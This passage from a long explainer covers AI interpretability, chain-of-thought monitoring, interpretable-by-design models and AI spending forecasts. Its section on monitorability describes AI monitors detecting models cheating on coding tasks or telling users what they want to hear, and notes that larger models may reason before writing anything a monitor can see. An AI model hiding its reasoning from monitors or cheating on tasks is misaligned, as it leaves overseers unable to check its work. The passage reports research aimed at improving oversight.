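In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither word appeared in the output. In another test, they asked the model to think of a sport, and the lens showed "soccer" just before the model answered "soccer". When they replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "rugby".

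They also split such patterns into the part that the lens can read and the rest. The readable part accounted for only about 6 or 7 percent of the variation in a typical pattern. Swapping this part put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the rest. When they suppressed the strongest readable patterns most heavily, the model failed nearly all of a set of questions that required two steps of reasoning, but it could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

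The readable part therefore matters far more than its share of the activity suggests, at least for reasoning and for what the model can report. But it never accounts for more than 10 percent of the variation in a layer's activity. The lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and it normally reads only concepts that a single token can name. For example, it lists "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they relate. Some of its lists make no sense to the researchers.

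When Gurnee and colleagues told models to keep something in mind, it tended to appear in the lens more often in larger models. This is evidence against the idea that readable structure disappears as models grow, though it doesn't show that people can read a larger share of a large model. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models, so outsiders can't relate the trend to parameter counts. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, but a full comparison across open-weight models of known size would be much stronger evidence.

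### Why a simple function can be hard to read

Wilson's argument that large networks tend to learn simple functions is a more general reason for optimism. If language models behave like his penalised polynomial, a model could have many more parameters without there being much more to understand.

The polynomial is unusually easy to read, however, because each coefficient has a fixed meaning. If the coefficient of x¹⁵ is zero, x¹⁵ plays no part. A neural network's parameters have no such meanings. Let R(z) stand for the usual non-linear step, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and take a network with four neurons:

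y = 2R(x + 1) − 2R(−x − 1) − R(x + 2) + R(−x − 2)

This network only returns its input. R(z) − R(−z) always equals z, so the formula reduces to 2(x + 1) − (x + 2), which is x. None of the four neurons computes x by itself, and many other sets of parameters would give the same result. The neurons could also be put in any of 24 orders without changing the function. Much of what someone sees in the parameters is therefore an accident of training.

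With one input, plotting the output would reveal the straight line. A language model has too many possible inputs to plot, so researchers have to find a simple description some other way, if one exists. This can be hard even when the description is short. For example, a program of a few lines can generate digits that look random, and reading the digits doesn't reveal the program. Even if researchers find the description, they may not be able to follow it.

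Language models also store many unrelated facts, which no simple function can replace, so a model that stores more facts needs a longer description. But length alone doesn't make a description hard to understand, since anyone can understand each entry in a long list of founding years. If a larger model used its extra parameters mainly to store facts, it would be more complex but not much harder to understand, whereas new ways of reasoning would give people more to work out.

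### Reading the chain of thought

People can read a model's chain of thought without looking inside the model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises the study *Monitoring Monitorability*, which tests how much reading the chain of thought reveals. Monitorability is how well a monitor, here a second AI model, can predict facts about a model's behaviour from what it can see of that model.

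The study has 13 tests of three kinds. In some, researchers change the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor must determine whether the change affected the answer. Others use problems with only a few known solutions, and the monitor must identify which one the model followed. In the rest, the monitor predicts something that researchers can check, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. The score is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80 percent and clears 90 percent scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

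Monitors did much better with the chain of thought than with only the model's actions and answers, and longer reasoning generally made models easier to monitor. Consistent with this, Gurnee and colleagues found that when they suppressed the readable patterns inside Sonnet, it solved mathematics problems much more reliably if it wrote out the steps than if it answered directly. Writing out the steps seems to move some of the work from inside the model into the text.

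A larger model could instead be harder to monitor, because it does more computation for each token and so may be able to finish more of its reasoning before it writes anything. To test this, OpenAI trained a series of models over a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, then trained them further on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. It ran each model with different amounts of reasoning. Among models with equal scores on ability tests, smaller ones that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor than larger ones that reasoned briefly.

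OpenAI calls the drawback of this choice a "monitorability tax". Suppose a hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, while one with 10 billion needs 20,000. The large model performs about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations and the small one 4 × 10¹⁴, so the more readable answer takes twice as much computation and may also take longer. A company that does not want to spend more can accept a slightly less capable model instead.

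This is the most direct evidence that size can make a language model harder to follow, but it has weaknesses. OpenAI trained each model only once, the middle-sized one did not fit the trend, and the ability tests resembled the training tasks. A bigger limitation for the frontier is that the comparison needs a small model that can match the large one. Where no small model can do the task, however long it reasons, a smaller model can't serve as a more readable alternative.

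*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to measure whether a person can follow a model's written reasoning and whether that reasoning contains everything needed to reach the answer. An AI grader gave several frontier models high marks for both on difficult tests, so even very capable models can produce readable reasoning. The method measures ordinary behaviour and does not test what happens if a model tries to hide something.

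OpenAI's own results were more mixed. Monitorability was very low in one test of whether models tell users what they want to hear. Two large rounds of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, did little harm to monitorability, but OpenAI warned that much larger rounds might harm it. OpenAI has since released test data and code and added results to the published safety reports for models from o3 to GPT-5.4. It later reported that monitorability decreased in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026.

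### More text than people can read

Readable reasoning helps only if somebody reads it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 on a group of about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A person who spent one minute on each message or file would need about 1,170 hours, or about seven months of full-time work, to read them all.

This obstacle depends on the number of agents and how much they write, not on how many parameters the model has. Small models may make it worse. In the invented example above, the small model was easier to monitor but wrote twenty times as much. If a company ran a thousand copies of it, the people in charge could understand any page they read but still not know what was on most of the others.

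The obvious remedy is to have AI monitors do the reading. OpenAI found that larger and more capable models generally make better monitors, so people would be relying on one model they cannot fully explain to check another. People would also have to review false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1 percent of 70,000 items, they would have 700 to check, which is manageable, but the monitor would also miss some items that mattered.

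OpenAI also tried asking models follow-up questions, such as whether they had made meaningful use of a hint. The reasoning that models wrote before replying helped monitors more than the replies did. These questions add text, but a company can limit them to answers that look suspicious.

### Non-disclosure

None of these methods reveals what a developer has chosen not to publish. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) measured disclosure in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the index's third edition. They contacted 23 companies and scored 13 on what each had disclosed about its most important model, including its training data, the computing power behind it, its risks and its effects on users. Seven companies supplied their own reports, and the researchers gathered public information about the other six.

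The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025, when companies fell into three groups:

| Companies | Average score in 2025 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

Part of the fall since 2024 comes from changes to the index. Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the questions and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, none of which scored well. But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs reported its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it was still among the top three. Scores also fell by 14 points at OpenAI, 29 at Meta and 37 at Mistral.

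Model size alone does not explain these scores. Midjourney, which makes image generators, scored 14, the same as xAI, which trains some of the largest language models. A large model is no harder to describe in a table of basic facts than a small one. Meta and OpenAI also went from the most open of six companies in 2023 to the least open in 2025, too large a change for size alone to explain.

Competition explains more, but its effect depends on who the customers are. IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon sell mainly to businesses, and they disclose much more than companies that sell to consumers or to both groups. Business buyers may ask for this information before they sign a contract. Companies are especially secretive about training data and compute, because those details could help a rival. They may also keep quiet about data because of legal risk. Anthropic, for example, paid $1.5 billion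 to settle a copyright case. Competition is a weaker explanation for why companies also say so little about how people use their models and what effects the models have.

Wan and colleagues think the scores mostly reflect how much each company prioritizes transparency. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures effort. It covers only 13 companies, and those that train the largest closed models are also each other's closest rivals, so the effects of size and competition can't be separated. The best test would be a company whose models grew while its competitors stayed the same, but there has been no such case.

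## Could capable models be built to be simple from the start?

Developers can already build simple models that make many predictions about people as accurately as complex ones. These predictions usually start from a table with meaningful columns, such as a person's age or number of missed payments. Nobody has done this for language. The language models that are easiest to understand are tiny, and they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of equal ability.

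### Replacing black boxes instead of explaining them

Cynthia Rudin of Duke University argues against using black-box models, with explanations added afterwards, for decisions about bail, medical treatment or loans. Such an explanation is usually a second model that imitates the first. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary. If the two agree 90 percent of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and users may not know which ones.

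A second model can also match the first one's predictions for different reasons. ProPublica fitted COMPAS scores with a model that included race, then accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race could reproduce the scores even if COMPAS does not. Explanations of image networks can also fail by leaving out too much. In one of Rudin's examples, a map of the image areas the network used was nearly the same for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

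People are also more likely to make mistakes when they use complicated models. If 1 percent of the 130 or more entries behind a COMPAS score contain a typing error, about 73 percent of forms have at least one (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A defendant could check the three-rule alternative in a few seconds. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three.

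Imperfect explanations can still be useful. Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine rather than anything about the patient. She accepts that even an explanation added afterwards would have revealed the problem. Her case is therefore strongest when an equally accurate simple model exists. She wrote in 2018 that, after working on many high-stakes problems in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, she had not yet found one that needed a complete black box.

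### Why a simple model often exists

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, give a mathematical reason to expect that a simple model can be nearly as accurate as the best one. They consider all the models whose error on a dataset is within a small margin of the best. They call these the Rashomon set, after a Japanese film in which four characters describe the same crime differently. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model.

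Suppose there are 100,000 possible models, of which 1,000 are good and 526, scattered at random, are simple. Each simple model has a 99 percent chance of not being good, so the chance that none is good is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5 percent. At least one simple model is therefore almost certain to be good. If only one of the 100,000 models were good, the chance that it was simple would be about 0.5 percent.

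The table shows how many of 100,000 models must be simple for a 99.5 percent chance that at least one of the simple models is good.

| Share of all models that are good | Simple models needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5,156 |
| 0.5% | 1,051 |
| 1% | 526 |
| 2% | 262 |
| 5% | 104 |

In practice, simple models are not a random sample, and Semenova, Rudin and Parr call this version artificial. A more realistic version assumes that every good complex model has a simple model close to it, and that a small change in a model causes only a small change in its error. The number of good simple models then grows with the size of the Rashomon set. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, often meet the first condition, because a tree with few questions can give nearly the same answers as one with many.

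Nobody can count the models that would do well on future data, so the size of the true Rashomon set is unknown. As a rule of thumb, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends an easy indirect test in which an analyst tries several very different methods on the same data. If the methods all score about the same, the Rashomon set is probably large and a simple model is worth looking for.

Noise helps explain why this happens so often. Noise means that the outcome is partly random, even for someone who knows everything in the table. Two people with identical credit records may behave differently because one of them loses a job. If a model is wrong in 5 percent of cases and chance then reverses 20 percent of the outcomes, its error rate rises to 23 percent. In a test on 1,000 cases, the typical random error in that rate rises from 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points, which makes it harder to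 tell the best model from others that are nearly as good.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that noise also pushes analysts towards simpler models. A complex model can fit the noise in its training data, which makes it do worse on new data. When analysts notice this, they switch to a simpler kind of model. A larger share of those models are good, so analysts may be able to find an even simpler one. Semenova, Chen and colleagues observed this larger share in 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions.

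### The 2018 credit-scoring challenge

A 2018 competition gave this idea a practical test. FICO, the main American credit-scoring company, supplied data on people's credit histories and whether they had defaulted on a loan. Entrants had to explain black-box models that predicted defaults, and the organisers believed that no model could be both accurate and easy to understand. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), seven methods do about equally well on the same data:

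| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Support vector machine (curved boundary) | 72.7% |
| Boosted decision trees | 72.3% |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% |
| Support vector machine (straight boundary) | 72.0% |
| Random forest | 69.7% |

Each figure varied by about two percentage points between test samples, so the additive model's lead over the neural network means little. But an additive model mostly adds up points, so a loan officer can see where a score comes from. A single decision tree with seven possible endings also reached about 72 percent, and a computer found it in 8.1 seconds.

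These models reached similar accuracy in different ways, as the Rashomon argument predicts. When the researchers scrambled a column called ExternalRiskEstimate, the boosted trees' loss rose by 18 percent, but the additive model's rose by only 1 percent. Logistic regression relied most on a measure of how much revolving credit a person was using, which made no difference to the additive model.

The organisers' belief is surprising given the company's history. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, recounts that Bruce Hoadley, who worked at FICO when it was called Fair, Isaac, described the same pattern in 2001. His scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connections that a colleague had built on the same data.

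The dataset does favour simple models in one respect, because people and other software had done much of the difficult work before any of the seven methods were applied to it. Its 23 columns summarise each person's credit history, and one of them, judging by its name, is a risk estimate from another source.

### Small models for software settings

Tim Menzies reports similar results in software engineering in *The Case for Compact AI* (Communications of the ACM). His program, BareLogic, searches tables of possible choices, such as software settings, for the one that works best. Testing a choice is slow and expensive, so the program is designed to test as few as possible.

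BareLogic checks four choices at random and ranks them by how close they come to the ideal result. It then splits them into a "best" group and the rest, and uses simple probability to pick the unchecked choice that looks most like the best group. It checks that one, ranks everything again and repeats. At the end, it returns the best choice it found and a small decision tree that people can read.

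Menzies scored BareLogic by how much it closed the gap between the average choice and the best one. If the average choice is 0.5 away from the ideal and the best is 0.1 away, a choice that is 0.14 away closes 90 percent of the gap. Across 63 tasks, BareLogic closed 62 percent of the gap with 8 checks, nearly 80 percent with 16 and almost 90 percent with 32. Using 64 checks hardly helped. Running all 63 tasks 20 times took three minutes on a laptop.

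The article does not compare BareLogic with random choice, which would be a useful test. The best of 32 random picks is, on average, in about the top 3 percent of the table, so random choice alone might close much of the gap. Menzies says he uses large language models a lot and does not want to replace them, but he objects that few researchers test anything else. In one review of hundreds of papers on language models in software engineering, only 5 percent had considered an alternative.

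### Why language, images and code are different

Choosing a program's settings is much easier than writing the program, and the case for simple models does not extend to tasks like writing programs. Rudin accepts that extremely complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language, which she attributes to a lack of noise. A picture of a chair always contains a chair, so models can keep improving until they are almost always right. Whether a borrower defaults on a loan depends partly on chance, so every method of predicting defaults soon reaches a limit.

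Noise is only part of the explanation, because the next word in a text is also partly unpredictable. The type of input matters too. A person's number of missed payments is informative without the other columns, but a single pixel is almost no help in telling whether a picture contains a chair. A decision tree that tested pixels one at a time would need a huge number of tests. The meaning of a word in a sentence or a line of code also depends heavily on what surrounds it.

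Language also fails the quick test, because large neural networks write text far better than decision trees or additive models do. Many different neural networks may write equally well, but that does not help us find a simple model if all of them are complex.

The Rashomon argument would work for language only if some readable kind of model could closely match a good language model and developers had a practical way to find it. The readable model would probably still be as long as an encyclopedia, since it would have to store as many unrelated facts.

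### Language models with few connections

OpenAI researchers have tried to build models that are simple from the start by removing most of a network's connections during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), they trained small language models on Python code. They began with every connection in place. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights, or connection strengths, to zero, and they kept fewer weights as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

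Each neuron in a weight-sparse model has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread one concept over many neurons, the way ordinary networks do. A mixture-of-experts model still has dense connections inside each expert.

Gao and colleagues then looked for the part of the model that did a particular job. They wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of units that could still do it while every other unit was held at its average value. The researchers call these units and their connections a circuit. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers disabled only the circuit, the model did much worse at the task.

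The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark and another records its type. At the end of the text, the model finds the earlier mark and copies its type.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one square bracket or two, which depends on whether the list is inside another list. It works like a short program:

1. Give each opening bracket a value of 1 and every other token a value of 0.
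2. Take the average over the whole text.
3. If the average is above a threshold, write two closing brackets. Otherwise, write one.

Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly writes two closing brackets. If the same list is 40 tokens long, the average is 0.05 and the model wrongly writes one. Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit and then confirmed it in the full model. Ordinary dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

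The researchers could explain only part of how a model kept track of a variable's type, and some concepts were still spread over several units. They chose three simple-looking circuits to study closely, and each took a researcher about a day. At that rate, explaining 10,000 equally simple behaviours would take one person about 45 years, so the work would have to be automated.

### The cost of sparse models

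Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. AI chips are built for dense blocks of numbers, so they gain little from scattered zeros. If the same ratio held for a model like DeepSeek V4-Pro, main training that might have cost $12 million to $55 million would cost $1.2 billion to $55 billion. Gao and colleagues expect better methods to reduce the penalty but think such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier.

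When the researchers made a model larger but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it became more capable and easier to interpret, since those weights could be placed among more possible connections. But they had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also warn that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

Their next goal is a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3. The largest would take 100 to 1,000 times GPT-3's training compute, or roughly 3 to 30 times the compute used in V4-Pro's main training. A large AI company could afford to train such a model for research, but it would be far behind the best models on sale.

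The later paper *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines two small sparse models in more detail: an OpenAI coding model and a model trained on simple stories. A substantial fraction of their nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models. This is progress for small models, but it does not show that the method works on large ones.

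### Named concepts and ordinary programs

Developers can also build a model to base its predictions on concepts that people have named. Such a model might score the text for "law", "French" and "polite request", then use those scores to predict the next word. A reader could see which concepts led to a word, and a developer could switch one off. But no list of named concepts covers everything a language model needs. Letting the model use unnamed concepts as well makes it more capable, but the named ones then explain less of what it does. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* found that more training compute can make models designed to be readable easier to read, but this does not establish that people could follow a frontier model built this way.

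Another approach is to turn a network into an ordinary program. In 2023, Friedman and colleagues trained networks whose circuits resemble programs in RASP, a small programming language for describing what transformers can compute. Short programs are easy to check. Three lines describe the bracket circuit, for example, and anybody can test them. But a program for everything a chatbot does could have millions of lines, and programmers already struggle to understand human-written software of that size.

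### The bitter lesson

The main objection to all these designs comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that AI researchers keep making the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first, but general methods that use more computation eventually do better. In chess, programs that searched enormous numbers of positions overtook those that relied on human ideas about strategy. Go, speech recognition and computer vision followed a similar course. A model that has to use human concepts, or stay small enough for people to read, might be overtaken in the same way.

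One reply is that developers can make simplicity part of what training tries to achieve, then let the computer work out how. Rudin does this by minimising

error rate + λ × size

where size is, for example, the number of endings in a decision tree, and λ is the amount of accuracy worth giving up to remove one. Suppose λ is 0.01. A tree with 7 endings and an error rate of 28 percent scores 0.28 + 0.07 = 0.35. A tree with 30 endings and an error rate of 25 percent scores 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55, so the smaller tree wins. Nobody tells the computer which questions the tree should ask.

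Finding the best answer to this problem can take an enormous amount of computation. CART, a popular method from 1984, avoided this by using rules of thumb to choose one question at a time. Its trees were readable but not very accurate, which helped convince people that simple models predict badly. Faster computers and better search methods can now find trees that are both small and accurate. This fits Sutton's lesson, since computation replaced a human shortcut.

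The reply is weaker for language models. On noisy tables, chance limits how accurate any model can be, so developers lose little by using extra computation to make a model simple. Language models are still improving, and computation used to make one readable could have made it more capable. Simplicity is also harder to define as a training goal for them. The number of endings in a decision tree is a reasonable measure of how easy it is to read, but a language model with few connections may still be impossible to follow.

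### How much ability would buyers give up?

Simple models may be just as accurate as complex ones on tabular data, but that has not been enough to make buyers switch. American courts kept using COMPAS after researchers had shown that three rules worked equally well. Part of the reason is that companies have little to gain from selling a model that anyone can easily copy. Rudin suggests requiring companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem, which would at least show buyers how much accuracy the complexity adds.

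A buyer who knows how much less accurate a simpler model is can estimate what the difference would cost. Suppose a bank makes 10,000 loan decisions a year and the simpler model is one percentage point less accurate. The bank would make 100 more mistakes a year, and if each costs $2,000, they would cost $200,000. The bank could compare that with what it would save on audits, complaints and legal disputes, and some lenders might well accept the cost.

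Few buyers would accept a weight-sparse language model today, because it needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an ordinary model of the same ability. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold each year, so a developer of sparse models would be almost three years behind at the low end of that range and more than four at the high end. If prices rose by the same ratio, $3 per million tokens would become $300 to $3,000.

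A twofold penalty would equal only about five months of growth in training compute. Hospitals, banks and government agencies often use software much older than that, and some might accept the delay in return for a model they could check. Ordinary chatbot users would have less reason to, because they can usually judge an answer without knowing how the model produced it. These are guesses, because no company sells a capable language model that is readable throughout, and nobody knows what buyers would pay for one.

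Developers may be able to keep using an ordinary, dense model and study it through a sparse one. Gao and colleagues trained small sparse models alongside a dense model, with a way to translate between their internal activity at each layer. This let them change a concept in the sparse model and carry the change over to the dense one. They suggest doing this for a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception, so that customers could keep using the more capable model. In their first trial, they altered the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a string, and the dense model became much more likely to close the string with the wrong mark.

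## Could money, power, data or law stop the growth?

Most buyers have little reason to accept simpler models while those models are so much more expensive to train and run, but outside limits could still force a change. The growth of computing could slow if developers ran short of money, electricity, memory chips or text, or if governments restricted what they build. Most of these limits would not shrink models, because a developer whose budget has stopped rising can still build a model as large as its last one. The main exception is a shortage of chips while use is growing quickly.

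### Spending has overtaken cash flow

The largest cloud companies used to pay for their data centers mostly out of their own earnings. In 2026, their capital expenditure will exceed their operating cash flow for the first time, according to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026). The comparison covers Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, which together spent about $97 billion in 2020 and will probably spend over $800 billion in 2026.

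The credit-rating agency Moody's expects these five and the cloud company CoreWeave to spend about $800 billion in 2026, as Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Moody's* (2026) reports. The six generated $644 billion in cash after dividends in the year to June, roughly $156 billion less, but the two figures cover different twelve-month periods.

The five largest companies also had about $770 billion of debt in mid-2026, plus $2.8 trillion of commitments that Moody's mostly leaves out of its debt figure. These commitments include about $1 trillion of data center leases that have not started yet. Moody's had put such leases at $662 billion in an earlier report, which Fortune (2026) covered in February. The leases strain the companies' finances, but they also make a sudden fall in computing less likely, because the companies have already promised to pay for the buildings.

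Moody's thinks most of these companies can take on more debt. But if cash keeps growing more slowly than investment, it expects borrowing costs to rise and eventually slow spending, mainly at companies with less financial room. Those companies account for a small share of AI investment, so several small ones could fail without much effect on the total. The Swiss bank UBS attributes about 8 percent of the investment to newer cloud companies and 80 percent to Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, according to Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027*.

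Forecasters disagree about how long the strain will last. S&P Global Ratings expects Oracle, SpaceX and the four largest cloud companies to spend more cash than they generate in 2026 and 2027, and not to recover until 2029, according to *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026). Investors expect the recovery in 2028, according to a UBS report described by ANI. JPMorgan was less concerned in June, but still expected capital expenditure to exceed operating cash flow in 2027, at over $1.1 trillion against just over $900 billion (Fortune, 2026).

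### Is revenue growing fast enough?

Cloud computing revenue is growing quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, Google Cloud's revenue grew 103 percent from a year earlier, Oracle's cloud revenue 62 percent and Microsoft Azure's 48 percent. All three growth rates were higher than in the previous quarter. These are the companies' own quarterly figures, which are normally unaudited, and they include ordinary cloud computing as well as AI.

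The figures for AI developers are less reliable. Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, and Axios reported in September that OpenAI's was close to $70 billion. Both figures come from unnamed sources and are unaudited. They are also annual rates, calculated by assuming that recent sales continue at the same level for a full year.

JPMorgan estimated in November 2025 that the industry would need about $650 billion in annual revenue to earn a 10 percent return on its planned investment, according to ServerNews' *Пузырь не страшен*. The two developers' reported revenue is about a fifth of that. Cloud companies earn much more, but some of their revenue comes from AI developers buying computing, so adding the figures would count that money twice. At the reported growth rates, reaching the target is possible but far from certain.

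### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

JPMorgan expects AI-related capital spending to nearly double to $1.4 trillion in 2027 and then level off in 2028. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Sees $450 Billion AI Debt Blitz in 2027 Before Plateau* reports that the bank expects a point in late 2027 or early 2028 when companies forecast roughly flat spending for the following quarter. Much of the construction due in 2027 is already paid for, so money raised that year will mostly pay for spending in 2028.

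UBS also expects a sharp slowdown. In July, it forecast that the hyperscalers' spending would grow by 76 percent in 2026, 25 percent in 2027 and 6 percent in 2028, according to *Investeringarna bakom AI mattas av i det tysta* (Colliander, 2026). By October it expected more spending in 2027, but thought growth could peak that year as companies ran short of cash. The table compares these forecasts with others, including the one in S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026). Some entries are calculated from growth rates.

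| Forecaster | What the forecast counts | 2026 ($ billion) | 2027 ($ billion) | 2028 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS, July | Hyperscalers | 673 | about 840 | about 890 |
| UBS, November | All AI investment | 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,500 |
| JPMorgan | All AI-related spending | over 700 | 1,400 | About level |
| Goldman Sachs | Hyperscalers' AI spending | about 800 | 1,200 | |
| Moody's | Five hyperscalers and CoreWeave | about 800 | over 1,000 | |
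| S&P Global Ratings | Five hyperscalers and SpaceX | | over 1,300 | Slower growth |

Forecasts can differ widely even within one bank. A week or two before UBS published its $1.4 trillion forecast, its chief economist, Arend Kapteyn, predicted that hyperscalers alone would spend $1.75 trillion in 2027, according to 东方财富网's *瑞银：AI基建撑起全球增长半边天 云厂商明年资本开支达1.75万亿美元* (2026).

Forecasts have so far been too low. In January, Moody's expected its six companies to invest $500 billion in data centers in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Data centers will need $3 trillion through 2030, Moody’s says* (2026). Its latest figure is $800 billion, though some of the increase may be spending on things other than data centers. UBS's *Why the potential of AI increasingly depends on execution in power* (2025) forecast $1.3 trillion of annual AI investment by 2030, but the bank now expects companies to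 pass that level in 2027.

These errors are a reason to doubt the exact date of the plateau, but not to assume that growth will continue. Forecasts made during a boom tend to be too low until the boom ends. S&P Global (2026) describes earlier cycles in which companies invested less for a while once the return on new investment no longer exceeded the cost of financing it.

Chip sales may also keep rising after total spending levels off. Broadcom, which designs AI chips for several large companies, expects its revenue from these chips to double to about $230 billion in its 2028 financial year, according to UBS's *Can AI infrastructure spending sustain market confidence?* (2026). That growth could come at its rivals' expense, but JPMorgan also expects financing to shift from buildings to chips. It thinks that by 2031 companies could need four times as much financing for chips as for buildings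 and power supply.

### What flat spending would do

Suppose spending on training stops rising and chips keep improving at the current rate. Epoch AI estimates that each dollar buys 49 percent more performance every year, so training compute would grow by a factor of 1.49 a year instead of 5. Under the Chinchilla rule, the best model size grows with the square root of training compute:

√1.49 ≈ 1.2 and √5 ≈ 2.2

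| | Spending keeps rising | Spending stays flat |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute per year | 5 times | 1.5 times |
| Growth in compute-optimal size per year | 2.2 times | 1.2 times |
| Training compute after three years | 125 times | 3.3 times |
| Compute-optimal size after three years | 11 times | 1.8 times |
| Time for compute-optimal size to double | 10 months | 3.5 years |

Flat spending would therefore greatly slow the growth in model size without reversing it. The calculation gives the model size that a training budget would justify, but developers may build smaller models, since they have often used extra compute to train on more text instead.

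For training compute to fall, spending would have to drop by more than 33 percent in a year (1 − 1/1.49). If a developer halved its training budget and then held it steady, a year later it could buy about three quarters as much compute as before the cut. Better chips would make up the rest of the loss about 21 months after the cut. A lasting reversal would take repeated deep cuts, and none of the forecasts in the table includes one.

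Developers could make the slowdown milder at first by shifting computing from experiments to final training runs. Doubling the share that OpenAI gave to those runs in 2024 would provide as much extra compute for them as 21 months of chip improvements, but it would work only once.

Existing chips also keep running, so available computing could grow by more than 49 percent a year for some time after spending levelled off. If purchases of computing power had always grown by a factor of 2.5 each year, all the chips in use would provide about 1.67 times as much computing as the latest year's purchases. If spending then stayed flat, the next year's purchases would add 1.49 times as much computing as the previous year's, making the total 1.9 times as large. The year after, the total would grow by a factor of 1.7. This calculation ignores chips that wear out or that companies replace.

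### How scarce chips could shrink models

When AI use grows faster than the supply of computing, the cost of answering users pushes developers toward smaller models. This pressure would be much stronger if spending stopped growing.

Take a model whose running costs over its life equal its training cost. Suppose the combined computing budget for the next model is t times as large. If the model keeps the same number of active parameters, the developer can divide the extra computing between training on more text and serving more users. With the loss formula refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues, the best size stays the same if the number of tokens served grows by a factor of

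2t − t^0.73

If use grows faster than this, the best size falls. If it grows more slowly, the best size rises.

| Yearly growth in the computing budget | Yearly growth in use above which the best size falls |
|---|---|
| 5 times (recent growth in training compute) | 6.8 times |
| 2.5 times (recent growth in chip sales) | 3.0 times |
| 1.49 times (flat spending, better chips) | 1.6 times |
| None | Any growth |

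While budgets grow fivefold a year, use would have to grow almost sevenfold a year to make the next model smaller. With flat spending, use would only have to grow by just over 60 percent. If use tripled in a year, the best model size would rise by about 84 percent with fivefold budget growth and fall by about 36 percent with flat spending.

If spending stops growing, the best model size could fall or rise, depending on the cause. If lenders refuse to finance more data centers while customers still want more answers, chips will be scarce and small models will be attractive. Companies could also respond by raising prices or limiting use, which would reduce the pressure to shrink models. But if spending stalls because customers lose interest, chips will sit idle and each extra parameter will cost less to run, which favors larger models.

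The first case seems closer to present conditions. Moody's does not expect demand for AI computing to weaken in 2027, and UBS reports that demand outgrew capacity sooner than planned. UBS lists slower revenue growth at AI developers and cloud companies using less of their capacity among the signs that would change its view. Either would point to the second case.

The formula covers only active parameters. A developer could reduce them and still add experts, so total parameters could keep rising if there were enough memory to hold them.

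### Power and construction

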